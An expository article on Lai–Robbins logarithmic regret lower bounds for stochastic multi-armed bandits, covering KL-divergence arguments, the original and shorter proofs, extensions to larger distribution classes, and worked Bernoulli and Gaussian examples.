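# Logarithmic Regret Lower Bounds for Stochastic Bandits and Their Use in Judging Multi-Agent Algorithms

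## What is a stochastic bandit, and how is regret counted?

A stochastic bandit is a mathematical model of repeated choice among options whose average rewards are unknown. In each round, a learner (a person or an algorithm) picks one option and receives a random reward from it, without seeing what the other options would have given. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible. The model goes back to William R. Thompson's 1933 article on medical trials, and large technology companies now use bandit algorithms to place adverts, recommend news and set prices. Lai and Robbins (1985) proved the best-known limit on a learner's performance in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*. A learner that does well on every problem in a class must lose at least a fixed multiple of log T (the natural logarithm, here and below) over T rounds, compared with someone who knew the best option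 from the start. Researchers have since extended this limit to groups of learners who share the same options, and they use it to judge how well such groups can do without a central controller.

Bandit problems take their vocabulary from gambling. An option is called an arm, and choosing it is called pulling it, after the lever of a slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". Lai and Robbins explained that the machine got this nickname because, in the long run, it takes people's money about as effectively as a human robber. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem's name to the 1950s, when Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush commissioned a two-lever machine to study how people learn.

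A stochastic bandit has K arms, and arm a has a fixed reward distribution with mean μₐ. An instance is one particular set of K distributions, and the horizon, T, is the number of rounds. Each pull of an arm yields an independent draw from its distribution. A pull does not change any arm, and in the basic model it carries no information about the others. M is the number of players acting at once. It equals 1 until later sections, where several players can collide on the same arm.

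The simplest arms are Bernoulli arms, which pay 1 with probability equal to their mean and 0 otherwise. The running example has five of them, with means 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4. The learner knows there are five Bernoulli arms but does not know their means.

### Clinical trials and the cost of finding out

Lai and Robbins called sequential clinical trials a "more worthy setting" for the problem than slot machines. The arms are treatments of unknown efficacy, the rounds are successive patients, and the reward is a recovery. A doctor exploits current knowledge by giving the treatment with the best record so far, and explores by trying another, which may be worse for the current patient but provides information that helps later ones.

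A small example from Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, separates the two motives. There are four patients and two treatments, and before the trial each treatment's success rate is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose the first treatment cures the first patient and fails the second. Both treatments now have an expected success rate of one half, the first because its record is mixed and the second because nobody has tried it. The choice between them makes no difference to the third patient's expected outcome, but it does affect the fourth's. The fourth patient's expected success rate is 7/12, or about 0.58, if the third gets the untried treatment, and 0.55 if the third gets the first treatment again. The untried treatment is therefore the better choice, solely because of the information it provides.

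Berry calculates that with 100 patients, the best possible strategy cures an expected 64.9%. Ignoring the results as they come in would cure 50%, and knowing the better treatment in advance would cure two thirds. The best strategy therefore falls short of full knowledge by fewer than two cures in 100 patients. Regret measures this kind of shortfall. Lai and Robbins analyze it separately for each instance, rather than averaging over assumed success rates as Berry does.

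Medical trials motivated the study of bandits, but for decades they rarely used bandit designs. Villar, Bowden and Wason (2013), in *Revisiting the multi-armed bandit model for the optimal design of clinical trials*, attributed this chiefly to the fact that such designs can greatly reduce a trial's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real difference between treatments. A trial that assigns most patients to the apparent winner collects little data on the alternative. Practice has since changed. Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, describe a review that found 39 completed or ongoing trials that shifted their assignment probabilities as results came in, some of which supplied pivotal evidence for drug approvals. Most such trials use methods only loosely related to the bandit algorithms studied in theory. Wilson,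 Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, mention one trial, not yet under way when they wrote, with a multi-arm bandit algorithm in its protocol. The dispute over power also shows a limit of regret as a measure, since regret reflects how well the patients in the sequence fare but not whether the trial reaches a firm conclusion.

### Regret as a count of pulls

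Write μ⋆ for the mean of the best arm. The gap of arm a is Δₐ = μ⋆ − μₐ, the amount that one pull of it costs on average. If Yₜ is the reward in round t, the regret at horizon T is

R(T) = T μ⋆ − E[Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_T],

where E denotes the expectation over everything random, including the learner's own choices. The first term is what a person who knew the best arm would expect to earn; the second is what the learner expects to earn.

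Almost every proof about bandits starts by rewriting this quantity. Take a single round. Once the learner has settled on arm a, the expected reward is μₐ whatever happened earlier, so the expected loss in that round is Δₐ. Regret is therefore the expected sum, over all rounds, of the gaps of the arms pulled. Now group the rounds by arm instead of by time. The gap Δₐ enters the sum once for every pull of arm a, and if Nₐ(T) is the number of those pulls up to round T, then

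R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ E[Nₐ(T)].

Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, derive the identity in one line by conditioning on the chosen arm. The identity uses expected pull counts because even a deterministic rule chooses arms based on past rewards, which are random. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, the identity appears in the 1985 paper but not in the 1952 paper in which Herbert Robbins introduced regret. Pulls of the best arm add no regret, so bounding the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm, from above or below, also bounds the regret.

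In the five-arm instance the gaps are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. A learner that rotates through the arms for 1,000 rounds pulls each one 200 times, so its regret is 200 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) = 240. Over 10,000 rounds its regret is 2,400. The regret grows in proportion to T because the learner never uses its observations to choose an arm.

Pure exploitation also has linear regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a rule they call follow-the-leader: pull every arm once, then always pull the arm with the highest average so far. With probability 0.1, the best arm gives a reward of 0 on its first pull. Unless all four other arms also give 0, which has probability 0.018, at least one of them then has a positive average, and that average stays positive. The best arm's average stays at zero, so the learner never pulls it again. This happens in just under a tenth of all runs, and each later round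 of such a run adds at least 0.1 to the regret. These runs alone therefore bring the expected regret at 10,000 rounds to at least 98, and it keeps growing linearly.

Regret as defined here is an expectation, so it does not measure how much losses vary between runs. In the follow-the-leader example, a run that goes wrong loses about 1,000 or more. A cautious user might prefer a learner with somewhat higher expected regret and fewer very large losses, but the bounds of Lai and Robbins concern only the expectation.

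### A guarantee for one algorithm, a limit for all of them

A cure for follow-the-leader is to give rarely pulled arms the benefit of the doubt. The algorithm UCB1, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced, adds a bonus to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. After t rounds, an arm with n pulls has a bonus of √(2 log t / n), which shrinks as the learner samples the arm and creeps up while the learner neglects it. An unlucky start can no longer banish the best arm for good. For any rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues proved that the regret of UCB1 never exceeds

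8 Σ (log T)/Δₐ + (1 + π²/3) Σ Δₐ,

with both sums over the inferior arms. On the five-arm instance this comes to about 156 log T + 5.

That is a guaranteed upper bound on the regret of one algorithm, UCB1. It establishes that logarithmic regret is possible, which is a great improvement on linear growth, but the number itself is hard to interpret. At 10,000 rounds the bound is about 1,440, well below the 2,400 of strict rotation. At 1,000 rounds it is about 1,080, more than twice what a learner would lose by pulling the worst arm every time. The bound is valid at both horizons but far too pessimistic at the shorter one. A reader cannot tell from the bound whether the slack lies in the algorithm or in the proof, or whether a better algorithm would have a tenth of the regret.

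Those questions call for a lower bound, a theorem that sets a level of regret below which no algorithm of a stated kind can go. The restriction to a stated kind is necessary because a learner that always pulls the first arm has zero regret on every instance where that arm is best, and linear regret on all the rest. Lai and Robbins excluded such learners by considering only uniformly good algorithms, whose regret grows more slowly than every positive power of T on every instance.

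Garivier and colleagues distinguish two sorts of lower bound. An instance-dependent bound, such as the Lai–Robbins bound, holds on every instance for every reasonable learner, with a constant determined by the reward distributions. Under a minimax bound, for any learner and any fixed horizon, there is some instance on which the regret is large. A minimax bound is useful for studying robustness, but it doesn't tell us how much regret a learner must incur on the five arms above.

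A lower bound is of little use alone. For example, "regret is at least zero" is correct for every bandit problem but worthless. A lower bound and an algorithm's regret guarantee must match to show that neither can be improved. Lattimore and Szepesvári advise working on the lower bound first, because this forces one to see what makes a problem hard, though they admit they have often not done so.

### Evidence per observation

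A bandit is hard because an inferior arm and a superior one can produce the same rewards for a while. How long the confusion lasts depends on how much each observation helps to tell the two reward distributions apart, which the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures.

Suppose an arm has mean 0.7 and someone wonders whether the mean might be 0.8. A reward of 1 counts slightly in favour of 0.8, because it is more probable under that hypothesis; the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is log(0.7/0.8) = −0.134. A reward of 0 counts for 0.7, and more strongly, with log(0.3/0.2) = 0.405. Since the true mean is 0.7, the first outcome occurs 70% of the time and the second 30%, so the average evidence per pull in favour of the truth is

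kl(0.7, 0.8) = 0.7 log(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 log(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.028.

The unit is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. Evidence from independent pulls adds up, so 100 pulls supply 2.8 nats on average, which corresponds to odds of about 17 to 1. Odds of 1,000 to 1 take about 245 pulls. For two Bernoulli arms with means p and q the general formula is

kl(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

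For arbitrary distributions P and Q, KL(P, Q) is likewise the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over observations x drawn from P, with densities in place of probabilities when rewards are continuous. It is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. The order of the arguments matters, since kl(0.8, 0.7) is about 0.026, slightly less than kl(0.7, 0.8).

For Gaussian arms with variance 1 the calculation is shorter. The log-ratio for an observation x, with true mean μ and alternative μ′, is half of (x − μ′)² − (x − μ)². On average the first square equals 1 + (μ − μ′)² and the second equals 1, which leaves

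KL = (μ − μ′)²/2,

half the squared gap between the means. Halving the gap therefore makes each observation worth a quarter as much. A difference of 0.1 yields only 0.005 nats per pull, under a fifth of the Bernoulli figure above, because unit-variance Gaussian rewards are much noisier than those of a Bernoulli arm with mean 0.7, whose variance is 0.21.

In a bandit the learner decides which arm to observe, and the total evidence depends on those decisions. Compare two instances, one in which arm a has distribution νₐ and another in which it has ν′ₐ. If the first is the true one, the expected evidence for it after T rounds is

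Σₐ E[Nₐ(T)] KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ).

Lattimore and Szepesvári prove this by writing the probability of a whole history as a product of the learner's choice probabilities and the reward probabilities. The learner applies the same rule to the same history in both instances, so the choice probabilities cancel from the ratio and only the reward probabilities remain. Suppose the second instance is the five-arm instance with the 0.7 arm's mean raised to 0.95, which makes it the best arm. Each pull of that arm contributes kl(0.7, 0.95), or about 0.32 nats, and pulls of the other four contribute nothing. The learner can therefore distinguish the two instances only by pulling that arm, and each pull adds 0.2 to the regret if the arm's mean is actually 0.7.

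## Why must regret grow at least like log T?

A learner that has found a good arm must still keep sampling the others, because any of them may be better than its rewards so far suggest. Suppose the 0.7 arm in the five-arm instance instead has a true mean of 0.91, just above the previous best of 0.9. Each pull of another arm then adds at least 0.01 to the regret, so a learner that abandons this arm after a few dozen pulls loses at least about 0.01 T, which is linear in the horizon. To keep its expected regret near log T, the learner must abandon the arm with probability at most 1/T, up to factors that grow more slowly than any power of T.

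On the original instance, where the arm's mean is 0.7, abandoning it is correct and happens in nearly every run. The same rule must therefore abandon the arm with probability close to 1 on this instance and about 1/T on the altered one. The two instances differ only in that arm's rewards, so those rewards must account for the factor of T between the probabilities, which requires log T nats of evidence. If the altered mean is only just above 0.9, each pull supplies about kl(0.7, 0.9) ≈ 0.154 nats on average, so the learner needs roughly log T / 0.154 pulls of the inferior arm. By this rough count, it needs 60 pulls over 10,000 rounds and another 15 for every tenfold increase in the horizon, because wrongly abandoning the arm loses more reward when more rounds remain.

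### The theorem

Lai and Robbins turned this reasoning into a theorem about arms whose distributions come from a known family with one unknown parameter, such as Bernoulli distributions or Gaussians with a common known variance. The KL divergence from any member of the family to one with a higher mean must be positive and finite, and it must change only slightly when the higher mean rises slightly. Every member must also have others with means just above its own, so that any inferior arm is slightly better than the original best arm in some other instance.

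The learner must be uniformly good, meaning that R(T)/T^α tends to zero for every α > 0 on every instance in the class. Regret of 100 log T or (log T)³ meets this condition, but regret of √T does not, because the ratio is always 1 when α = 1/2. The upper bound of Auer and colleagues shows that UCB1 is uniformly good for rewards between 0 and 1. The ratio can tend to zero at different rates on different instances, so regret may take far longer to fall below T^α on a hard instance than on an easy one.

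The terminology varies. Chan (2017), in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, uses "uniformly good", Garivier and colleagues use "uniformly fast convergent", and *Learning the distribution with largest mean* (2017) uses "uniformly efficient". Lattimore and Szepesvári call such learners "consistent", but Lai and Robbins used that word for a much weaker property, that the average reward per round converges to μ⋆. In 1952, Robbins described a rule for two arms that is consistent in this weaker sense. It pulls each arm at its own sparse, prearranged sequence of rounds and otherwise pulls the arm with the higher average. If the prearranged rounds are 1, 4, 9, 16, … for one arm and 2, 5, 10, 17, … for the other, the rule is consistent but makes about √T forced pulls of the inferior arm, so it is not uniformly good. According to *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), nobody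 knew a rule with asymptotically the smallest regret until the 1985 paper.

Let νₐ be the distribution of an inferior arm a and ν⋆ that of the best arm. Theorem 2 of Lai and Robbins concerns the number of pulls. For every ε > 0, the probability that

Nₐ(T) ≥ (1 − ε) log T / KL(νₐ, ν⋆)

tends to 1 as T grows, and consequently

lim inf E[Nₐ(T)] / log T ≥ 1 / KL(νₐ, ν⋆).

The "lim inf" is the lowest level to which the ratio keeps returning as T grows. The ratio may be below the right-hand side at any particular horizon, but it can be below by a given fixed margin at only finitely many horizons.

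Theorem 1 follows in one line from the identity R(T) = Σₐ Δₐ E[Nₐ(T)]. Multiplying each arm's bound by its gap and adding up over the inferior arms gives

lim inf R(T) / log T ≥ Σₐ Δₐ / KL(νₐ, ν⋆).

Each term of the sum is the regret per nat of evidence, which is the regret from one pull of an inferior arm divided by the evidence that pull provides. The learner has to gather log T nats of evidence about every inferior arm separately, since pulls of one arm carry no information about another.

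To bound the pulls of arm a in Theorem 2, Lai and Robbins use only the learner's behaviour on instances where a is the unique best arm. They assume nothing about the learner's regret on the instance where a is inferior. The learner therefore has to pull the 0.7 arm because it performs well on other instances, where that arm is best.

Lai and Robbins credit Reimnitz with an earlier rule for two Bernoulli arms whose regret is of order log T, though its constant is larger than necessary. Their 1985 theorem showed that no uniformly good rule could improve on this order, and it gave the smallest possible constant.

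### The original proof

The 1985 proof compares the true instance, with probabilities P and expectations E, to an altered one with probabilities P′ and expectations E′. Fix an inferior arm a and a small number δ between 0 and 1.

To build the altered instance, Lai and Robbins first choose from the family a distribution λ whose mean is above μ⋆ but close enough to it that KL(νₐ, λ) is at most (1 + δ) KL(νₐ, ν⋆). The three conditions on the family guarantee that such a λ exists. They then give arm a the distribution λ and leave the other arms unchanged, which makes a the unique best arm. In the running example, raising arm a's mean from 0.7 to 0.901 gives a divergence of 0.156, which is within 2% of the 0.154 for a mean of exactly 0.9.

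Next they bound the chance of few pulls on the altered instance. Call the number of pulls "few" if it is below

m = (1 − δ) log T / KL(νₐ, λ).

Every pull of another arm now costs at least some fixed amount, so a uniformly good learner makes few such pulls: for any α > 0, their expected number E′[T − Nₐ(T)] is o(T^α), meaning that it tends to zero when divided by T^α. Choose α smaller than δ. A run with fewer than m pulls of arm a contains more than T − m pulls of other arms, which is nearly all of them. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds a given level with probability at most its mean divided by that level. Hence

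P′(Nₐ(T) < m) ≤ E′[T − Nₐ(T)] / (T − m) = o(T^(α−1)).

This is the precise form of the claim that a good learner can neglect the best arm only with probability of about 1/T.

The proof then has to carry this small probability back to the true instance. Let L be the sum of log(νₐ(y)/λ(y)) over all rewards y that the learner has received from arm a, with νₐ(y) and λ(y) standing for the probabilities or densities of y. This is the evidence gathered for the true instance against the altered one, and e^L is the ratio of the probabilities that the two instances assign to the whole history. On any set of histories where L is at most c, the true probability is therefore at most e^c times the altered one. With c = (1 − α) log T, that factor is T^(1−α), and so

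P(Nₐ(T) < m and L ≤ (1 − α) log T) ≤ T^(1−α) P′(Nₐ(T) < m) → 0.

In the remaining case, the learner pulls arm a fewer than m times but still has more than (1 − α) log T nats of evidence against the altered instance. When νₐ is the true distribution, L grows by KL(νₐ, λ) per pull on average, so after m pulls it is near (1 − δ) log T, which is less than (1 − α) log T because α is smaller than δ. However, the learner decides when to stop pulling the arm and may stop when the evidence happens to be unusually strong. Lai and Robbins therefore bound the largest value that L takes during the first m pulls, not just its final value. By the strong law of large numbers, this maximum divided by m also converges to KL(νₐ, λ), so the probability that the maximum exceeds (1 − α) log T tends to zero.

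The two cases show that P(Nₐ(T) < m) tends to zero. Since m is at least (1 − δ)/(1 + δ) times log T / KL(νₐ, ν⋆) and δ can be arbitrarily small, the theorem follows. The bound on the expectation also follows, because a count that is at least m with probability close to 1 has a mean close to m or above it.

The proof's central step, splitting the runs by whether the log-likelihood ratio L exceeds a threshold γ, is still in use. *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms* (2026) applies an inequality of this form to a worst-case problem and traces it to Degenne and Koolen (2019), who used it for instance-dependent bounds. The general inequality is that if X lies between 0 and b, then E[X] is at most e^γ E′[X] + b P(L > γ). Setting X to 1 when the learner makes few pulls of arm a and to 0 otherwise gives the split that Lai and Robbins used.

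### A shorter proof

Garivier and colleagues avoid both the explicit threshold and the law of large numbers. They start from the previous section's identity, that the KL divergence between the two distributions of the whole history equals the sum over arms of expected pulls times the divergence per pull. When only arm a differs, the sum reduces to E[Nₐ(T)] KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ), where ν′ₐ is the arm's altered distribution.

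They combine this with a general fact called the data-processing inequality, by which no summary of a set of data can distinguish two hypotheses better than the data themselves. Let Z be any number between 0 and 1 computed from the history, and toss a coin that lands heads with probability Z. Overall, the coin lands heads with probability E[Z] on one instance and E′[Z] on the other. The divergence between the two coins cannot exceed that between the histories, and so

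E[Nₐ(T)] KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ kl(E[Z], E′[Z]).

We choose Z = Nₐ(T)/T, the fraction of rounds spent on arm a. A uniformly good learner must make the expected fraction nearly 0 on the true instance and nearly 1 on the altered one, and Bernoulli distributions with such different means have a large divergence.

The inequality holds at every horizon, so one can put numbers into it. Suppose that when the 0.7 arm has mean 0.91, a certain learner gives it all but 100 of 10,000 rounds on average. One pull supplies kl(0.7, 0.91) ≈ 0.178 nats. When the mean is really 0.7, the same learner must then satisfy

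0.178 E[Nₐ(T)] ≥ kl(E[Nₐ(T)]/10,000, 0.99),

which requires at least 26 expected pulls. For this learner the number is a strict guarantee, whereas the rough count of 60 given earlier was an extrapolation from infinite horizons.

To reach the theorem, Garivier and colleagues replace kl by something simpler. From its formula one can drop a non-negative term and bound another below by −log 2, which leaves kl(p, q) ≥ (1 − p) log(1/(1 − q)) − log 2. In the present case this reads

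E[Nₐ(T)] KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ (1 − E[Nₐ(T)]/T) log(T / (T − E′[Nₐ(T)])) − log 2.

On the altered instance, the expected number of pulls of other arms, T − E′[Nₐ(T)], is below T^α for all large T, so the logarithm is at least (1 − α) log T. On the true instance, E[Nₐ(T)]/T tends to zero. Dividing by log T and letting T grow shows that the limit inferior of E[Nₐ(T)]/log T is at least (1 − α)/KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ). This holds for every α > 0, so the limit inferior is at least 1/KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ). Moving the altered mean down towards μ⋆ then gives the Lai–Robbins constant.

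Lattimore and Szepesvári take another short route in their chapter on instance-dependent bounds, and it makes the trade-off between the two instances especially plain. They ask only whether arm a receives more than half of the rounds. If it does on the true instance, the learner loses at least Δₐ T/2. If it does not on the altered instance, the learner loses at least Δ′ T/2, where Δ′ is the raised arm's lead over the next best. By an inequality of Bretagnolle and Huber, the probabilities of these two failures add up to at least half of e^(−D), where D is the divergence between the histories. It follows that

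E[Nₐ(T)] KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ log( T min(Δₐ, Δ′) / (4 (R(T) + R′(T))) ),

with R′(T) for the regret on the altered instance. Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, restates the result in this form. If both regrets are below T^α, the right-hand side is at least (1 − α) log T plus a constant, which is the theorem again. A learner that pulls arm a less often must accept a larger total of regret across the two instances.

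The shorter proofs bound only the expected number of pulls, while the 1985 argument shows that nearly every run contains about that many. A learner that pulled an inferior arm very often in a few runs and hardly ever in the rest could satisfy the bound on the mean, but Theorem 2 rules it out. The advantage of the proof by Garivier and colleagues is that it needs no regularity conditions on the reward distributions, which in particular need not belong to a one-parameter family.

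### Larger classes of distributions

In a one-parameter family, an inferior arm can become the best in essentially one way, by an increase in its parameter. In larger classes many different distributions have a mean above μ⋆, and the learner has to rule out all of them. Burnetas and Katehakis (1996), in *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Sequential Allocation Problems*, extended the bound to families with several parameters by replacing the divergence to the best arm with the divergence to the nearest such distribution. For a class D of possible reward distributions, define

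K_inf(νₐ, μ⋆) = inf { KL(νₐ, ν′) : ν′ in D, mean of ν′ > μ⋆ },

where inf stands for the greatest lower bound. The bounds become

lim inf E[Nₐ(T)] / log T ≥ 1 / K_inf(νₐ, μ⋆) and lim inf R(T) / log T ≥ Σₐ Δₐ / K_inf(νₐ, μ⋆).

Burnetas and Katehakis still needed mild conditions on the class. Garivier and colleagues removed these conditions with an argument that works for every altered distribution ν′ₐ with a mean above μ⋆, so one can pick the distribution that gives the largest lower bound. For Bernoulli arms, or Gaussian arms with known variance, the divergence rises with the mean of the alternative, so the alternatives with the smallest divergence have means just above μ⋆. The formula then reduces to that of Lai and Robbins.

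Gaussian arms with unknown variances show what the infimum changes. If an arm has standard deviation σ and everyone knows it, the divergence to an alternative with mean μ⋆ is Δₐ²/(2σ²). If the variance is unknown, the alternative may have a different one, and the closest choice turns out to be σ² + Δₐ². The low rewards then look like bad luck from a noisier arm with a higher mean. Substituting that variance gives

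K_inf = ½ log(1 + Δₐ²/σ²),

the constant that Chan attributes to Burnetas and Katehakis. With a gap of one standard deviation, a pull supplies 0.35 nats instead of 0.5, so the lower bound on the number of pulls rises by 44%. With a gap of two standard deviations it rises to about two and a half times its former value. Knowing the variance is worth most when the arms are far apart.

The alternative distribution that attains the infimum need not be a small shift of the true one. *An Asymptotically Optimal Policy for Uniform Bandits* (2015) applies the constant of Burnetas and Katehakis to arms with uniform distributions. Suppose that an arm is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, that the learner does not know the endpoints, and that the best arm has mean 0.75. The nearest alternative with that mean is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1.5. Every reward the arm produces is possible under both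 distributions, but its density is 1.5 times as high under the true one. Each pull therefore supplies log 1.5, or about 0.41 nats, of evidence against the alternative whatever its outcome, and this evidence comes entirely from the absence of rewards above 1.

A larger class can only lower the infimum and so raise the bound, since the learner has more alternatives to exclude. If the class contains every distribution with a finite mean, the infimum is zero, because adding a tiny probability ε of an enormous reward to the arm's distribution lifts the mean above μ⋆ while the divergence is only about ε. Regret then has to grow faster than any multiple of log T for a learner that is uniformly good on the whole class. If no distribution in the class has a mean above μ⋆, the infimum is infinite by convention and the bound is zero.

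### Where the proof loses information

All of these arguments start from an exact equality between the divergence of the histories and the arms' expected pulls weighted by their divergences, but each later step loses some precision. In the example with 10,000 rounds, using the simpler expression for kl would have lowered the guaranteed minimum from 26 pulls to 22. Balsubramani names each loss and gives an exact expression for it, in what he calls a ledger, and follows the same chain of steps through 34 results on bandits, sequential tests and Markov decision processes. For the Lai–Robbins bound, the ledger provides a way to find out why a real algorithm's regret at a practical horizon differs from the constant times log T, while leaving the theorem and its constant unchanged.

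Balsubramani tried this on film ratings. The arms were the ten most-rated films in the MovieLens 100K data set, and each pull drew one of the film's ratings at random. In one version the reward was 1 for a rating of at least 4 and 0 otherwise; in another it was the rating rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. After 20,000 rounds, the asymptotically optimal algorithms had regret of only 53% to 81% of the Lai–Robbins constant times log T. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the limit as T goes to infinity. The ledger takes the ratio of each algorithm's regret to this bound and splits the difference between that ratio and 1 into four parts that add up exactly.

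| Step in the proof | Contribution to the ratio |
|---|---|
| Summarizing the history by the fraction of rounds spent on the arm | +0.54 to +0.98 |
| Replacing kl by the simpler expression | +0.06 to +0.07 |
| Using an altered mean 0.02 above the best arm, rather than one arbitrarily close to it | −0.24 to −0.36 |
| Replacing the algorithm's own behaviour on the altered instance by the uniformly good guarantee, and letting T go to infinity | −0.77 to −0.87 |

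The large positive entry is evidence the learner has collected but the proof does not use. The fraction of rounds spent on an arm contains much less information about which instance is true than the full record of pulls and rewards. When applied to that fraction alone, the inequality of Garivier and colleagues gave a lower bound of only 16% to 37% of the pulls that the asymptotically optimal algorithms made.

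The last entry works in the opposite direction and is larger than the whole shortfall below the bound. The theorem requires log T nats of evidence because, in the limit, a uniformly good learner almost always plays the best arm. At 20,000 rounds the algorithms were still far from that ideal on the altered instances, so they needed less evidence on the true one. Likewise, the learner in the earlier example still gave 100 of its 10,000 rounds to other arms, so its inequality contained log 100 (4.6 nats) instead of the asymptotic theorem's log 10,000 (9.2 nats).

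This split depends partly on the choice of altered instance. With means further above the best arm, the first and third contributions grow by nearly equal amounts, and the last shrinks to between −0.55 and −0.75. Balsubramani also cannot separate the two components of the last entry. Being uniformly good is a condition on limits, so it provides no number to compare with an algorithm's behaviour at a given horizon.

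He also examines whether a sharper test between the two instances would improve the bound at a fixed horizon. He replaces the KL divergence of the histories with twice their Bhattacharyya divergence, which is based on the overlap of the two distributions. This quantity is never larger than the KL divergence. If a learner fixes its numbers of pulls in advance and the two means are close, the change nearly halves the exponent in the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, so the guaranteed minimum chance of error for the same number of pulls is much higher. The bound improves far less for adaptive learners. On simplified two-arm versions of the film problem, it improved by a factor of 1.03 to 1.40 after 3,000 rounds. The improvement is small because a good bandit algorithm stops sampling an arm once the evidence against it reaches about log t, so the total evidence varies little from run to run. If it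 did not vary at all, the two measures would be equal.

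## How does the bound depend on the gaps and the horizon?

Each pull of a unit-variance Gaussian arm with gap Δ supplies Δ²/2 of the necessary log T nats, so in the long run the arm requires about

(2/Δ²) log T pulls, at a cost of (2/Δ) log T in regret.

An arm with a gap of 0.2 needs 50 log T pulls and adds 10 log T to the regret. An arm with a gap of 0.1 needs 200 log T pulls and adds 20 log T. Halving the gap halves the regret per pull but quadruples the number of pulls, because the evidence from each pull shrinks with the square of the gap, so the arm's total regret doubles. The arms that are almost as good as the best one therefore account for most of the bound. If the rewards have variance σ², an arm with gap Δ adds (2σ²/Δ) log T to the regret.

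In the formula, the regret from an arm grows without limit as its gap approaches zero, yet an arm with a gap of exactly zero is itself a best arm and adds no regret. These two facts are consistent because the formula describes an arm with a tiny gap only when the horizon is very long.

### Bernoulli arms and the five-arm example

Bernoulli arms follow the same pattern, but their variance depends on their means. Garivier and colleagues use Taylor's theorem to show that kl(p, q) equals (p − q)²/(2r(1 − r)) for some r between p and q. Since r(1 − r) is the variance of a Bernoulli arm with mean r, an inferior arm contributes exactly 2r(1 − r)/Δ to the constant. This is at most 1/(2Δ), because the variance is at most 1/4. In *Bandit theory, part I*, Bubeck (2016) summarizes the Lai–Robbins constant as 1/(2Δ), correct "up to a variance-like term". When the gap is small, r is close to μ⋆ and the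 contribution is close to 2μ⋆(1 − μ⋆)/Δ.

For the five-arm instance, with the best mean at 0.9, the exact contributions and the two approximations are as follows.

| Mean | Gap Δ | kl(mean, 0.9) | Exact: Δ/kl | 1/(2Δ) | 2μ⋆(1 − μ⋆)/Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.044 | 2.25 | 5.00 | 1.80 |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.154 | 1.30 | 2.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.511 | 0.78 | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.751 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
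| Total | | | 5.00 | 9.75 | 3.51 |

The Lai–Robbins bound for this instance is about 5.00 log T, or 69 at T = 1,000,000. This corresponds to fewer than 450 suboptimal pulls: about 311 of the 0.8 arm, 90 of the 0.7 arm, 27 of the 0.5 arm and 18 of the 0.4 arm. The 0.8 arm accounts for 45% of the regret. The UCB1 guarantee on the same instance is 156 log T + 5, with a leading constant 31 times as large.

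The first approximation gives nearly twice the true constant here, and the second understates it by 30%. Under a pure 1/Δ rule, the 0.4 arm would contribute a fifth as much regret as the 0.8 arm, but the true ratio is closer to 0.3.

The error can be much larger when the means are near 0 or 1. For example, an inferior arm with a gap of 0.1 contributes 4.98, almost exactly 1/(2Δ), if the two means are 0.45 and 0.55, but only 0.59 if they are 0.89 and 0.99. In the second case, a reward of 0 is 11 times as probable under the arm's true mean as under a mean of 0.99, so each 0 supplies 2.4 nats of evidence, and 11% of pulls give a 0. The contribution rises to 1.23 if the means are 0.01 and 0.11, because the inferior arm then almost always gives a reward of 0, and each 0 supplies only about 0.11 nats.

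### The formula at short horizons

The Lai-Robbins theorem describes the limit of large T, so at a short horizon its formula can exceed the largest possible regret. Take two Gaussian arms with variance 1 and a gap of 0.1. At T = 1,000 the formula gives 20 × 6.9 = 138, but a learner that pulled the inferior arm in every round would have a regret of only 100. Choosing arms by coin toss would give an expected regret of 50, and this regret stays below the formula until about round 3,230.

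Garivier and colleagues use Thompson sampling to illustrate the problem. This algorithm draws a plausible mean for each arm from its posterior distribution and pulls the arm with the highest draw. Their six Bernoulli arms have means of 0.05, 0.04, 0.02, 0.015, 0.01 and 0.005, for which the Lai–Robbins constant is about 16.3. At T = 1,000 the formula gives 112, but the largest possible regret is 45. In their simulations, regret at first rose almost in a straight line and was still far below the formula's value at the longest horizons plotted.

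Regret starts out linear because the learner cannot favour the best arm before it has evidence of which arm that is. To make this precise, Garivier and colleagues assume only that the learner does at least as well as random choice, in the sense that a best arm receives at least T/K pulls on average, on every instance and at every horizon. They then reuse the inequality from their proof of the Lai–Robbins bound. On the altered instance, where arm a is the best, its expected share of the rounds is at least 1/K. Suppose its share on the true instance is smaller than that. It has then received fewer than T/K pulls on average, and the evidence from those pulls limits how far the two shares can differ. The result is

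E[Nₐ(T)] ≥ (T/K) (1 − √(2T K_inf(νₐ, μ⋆))).

Up to T = 1/(8 K_inf), even an inferior arm receives at least half of an equal share of the pulls. For two unit-variance Gaussian arms, this guarantee lasts 25 rounds if the gap is 0.1 and 2,500 rounds if it is 0.01.

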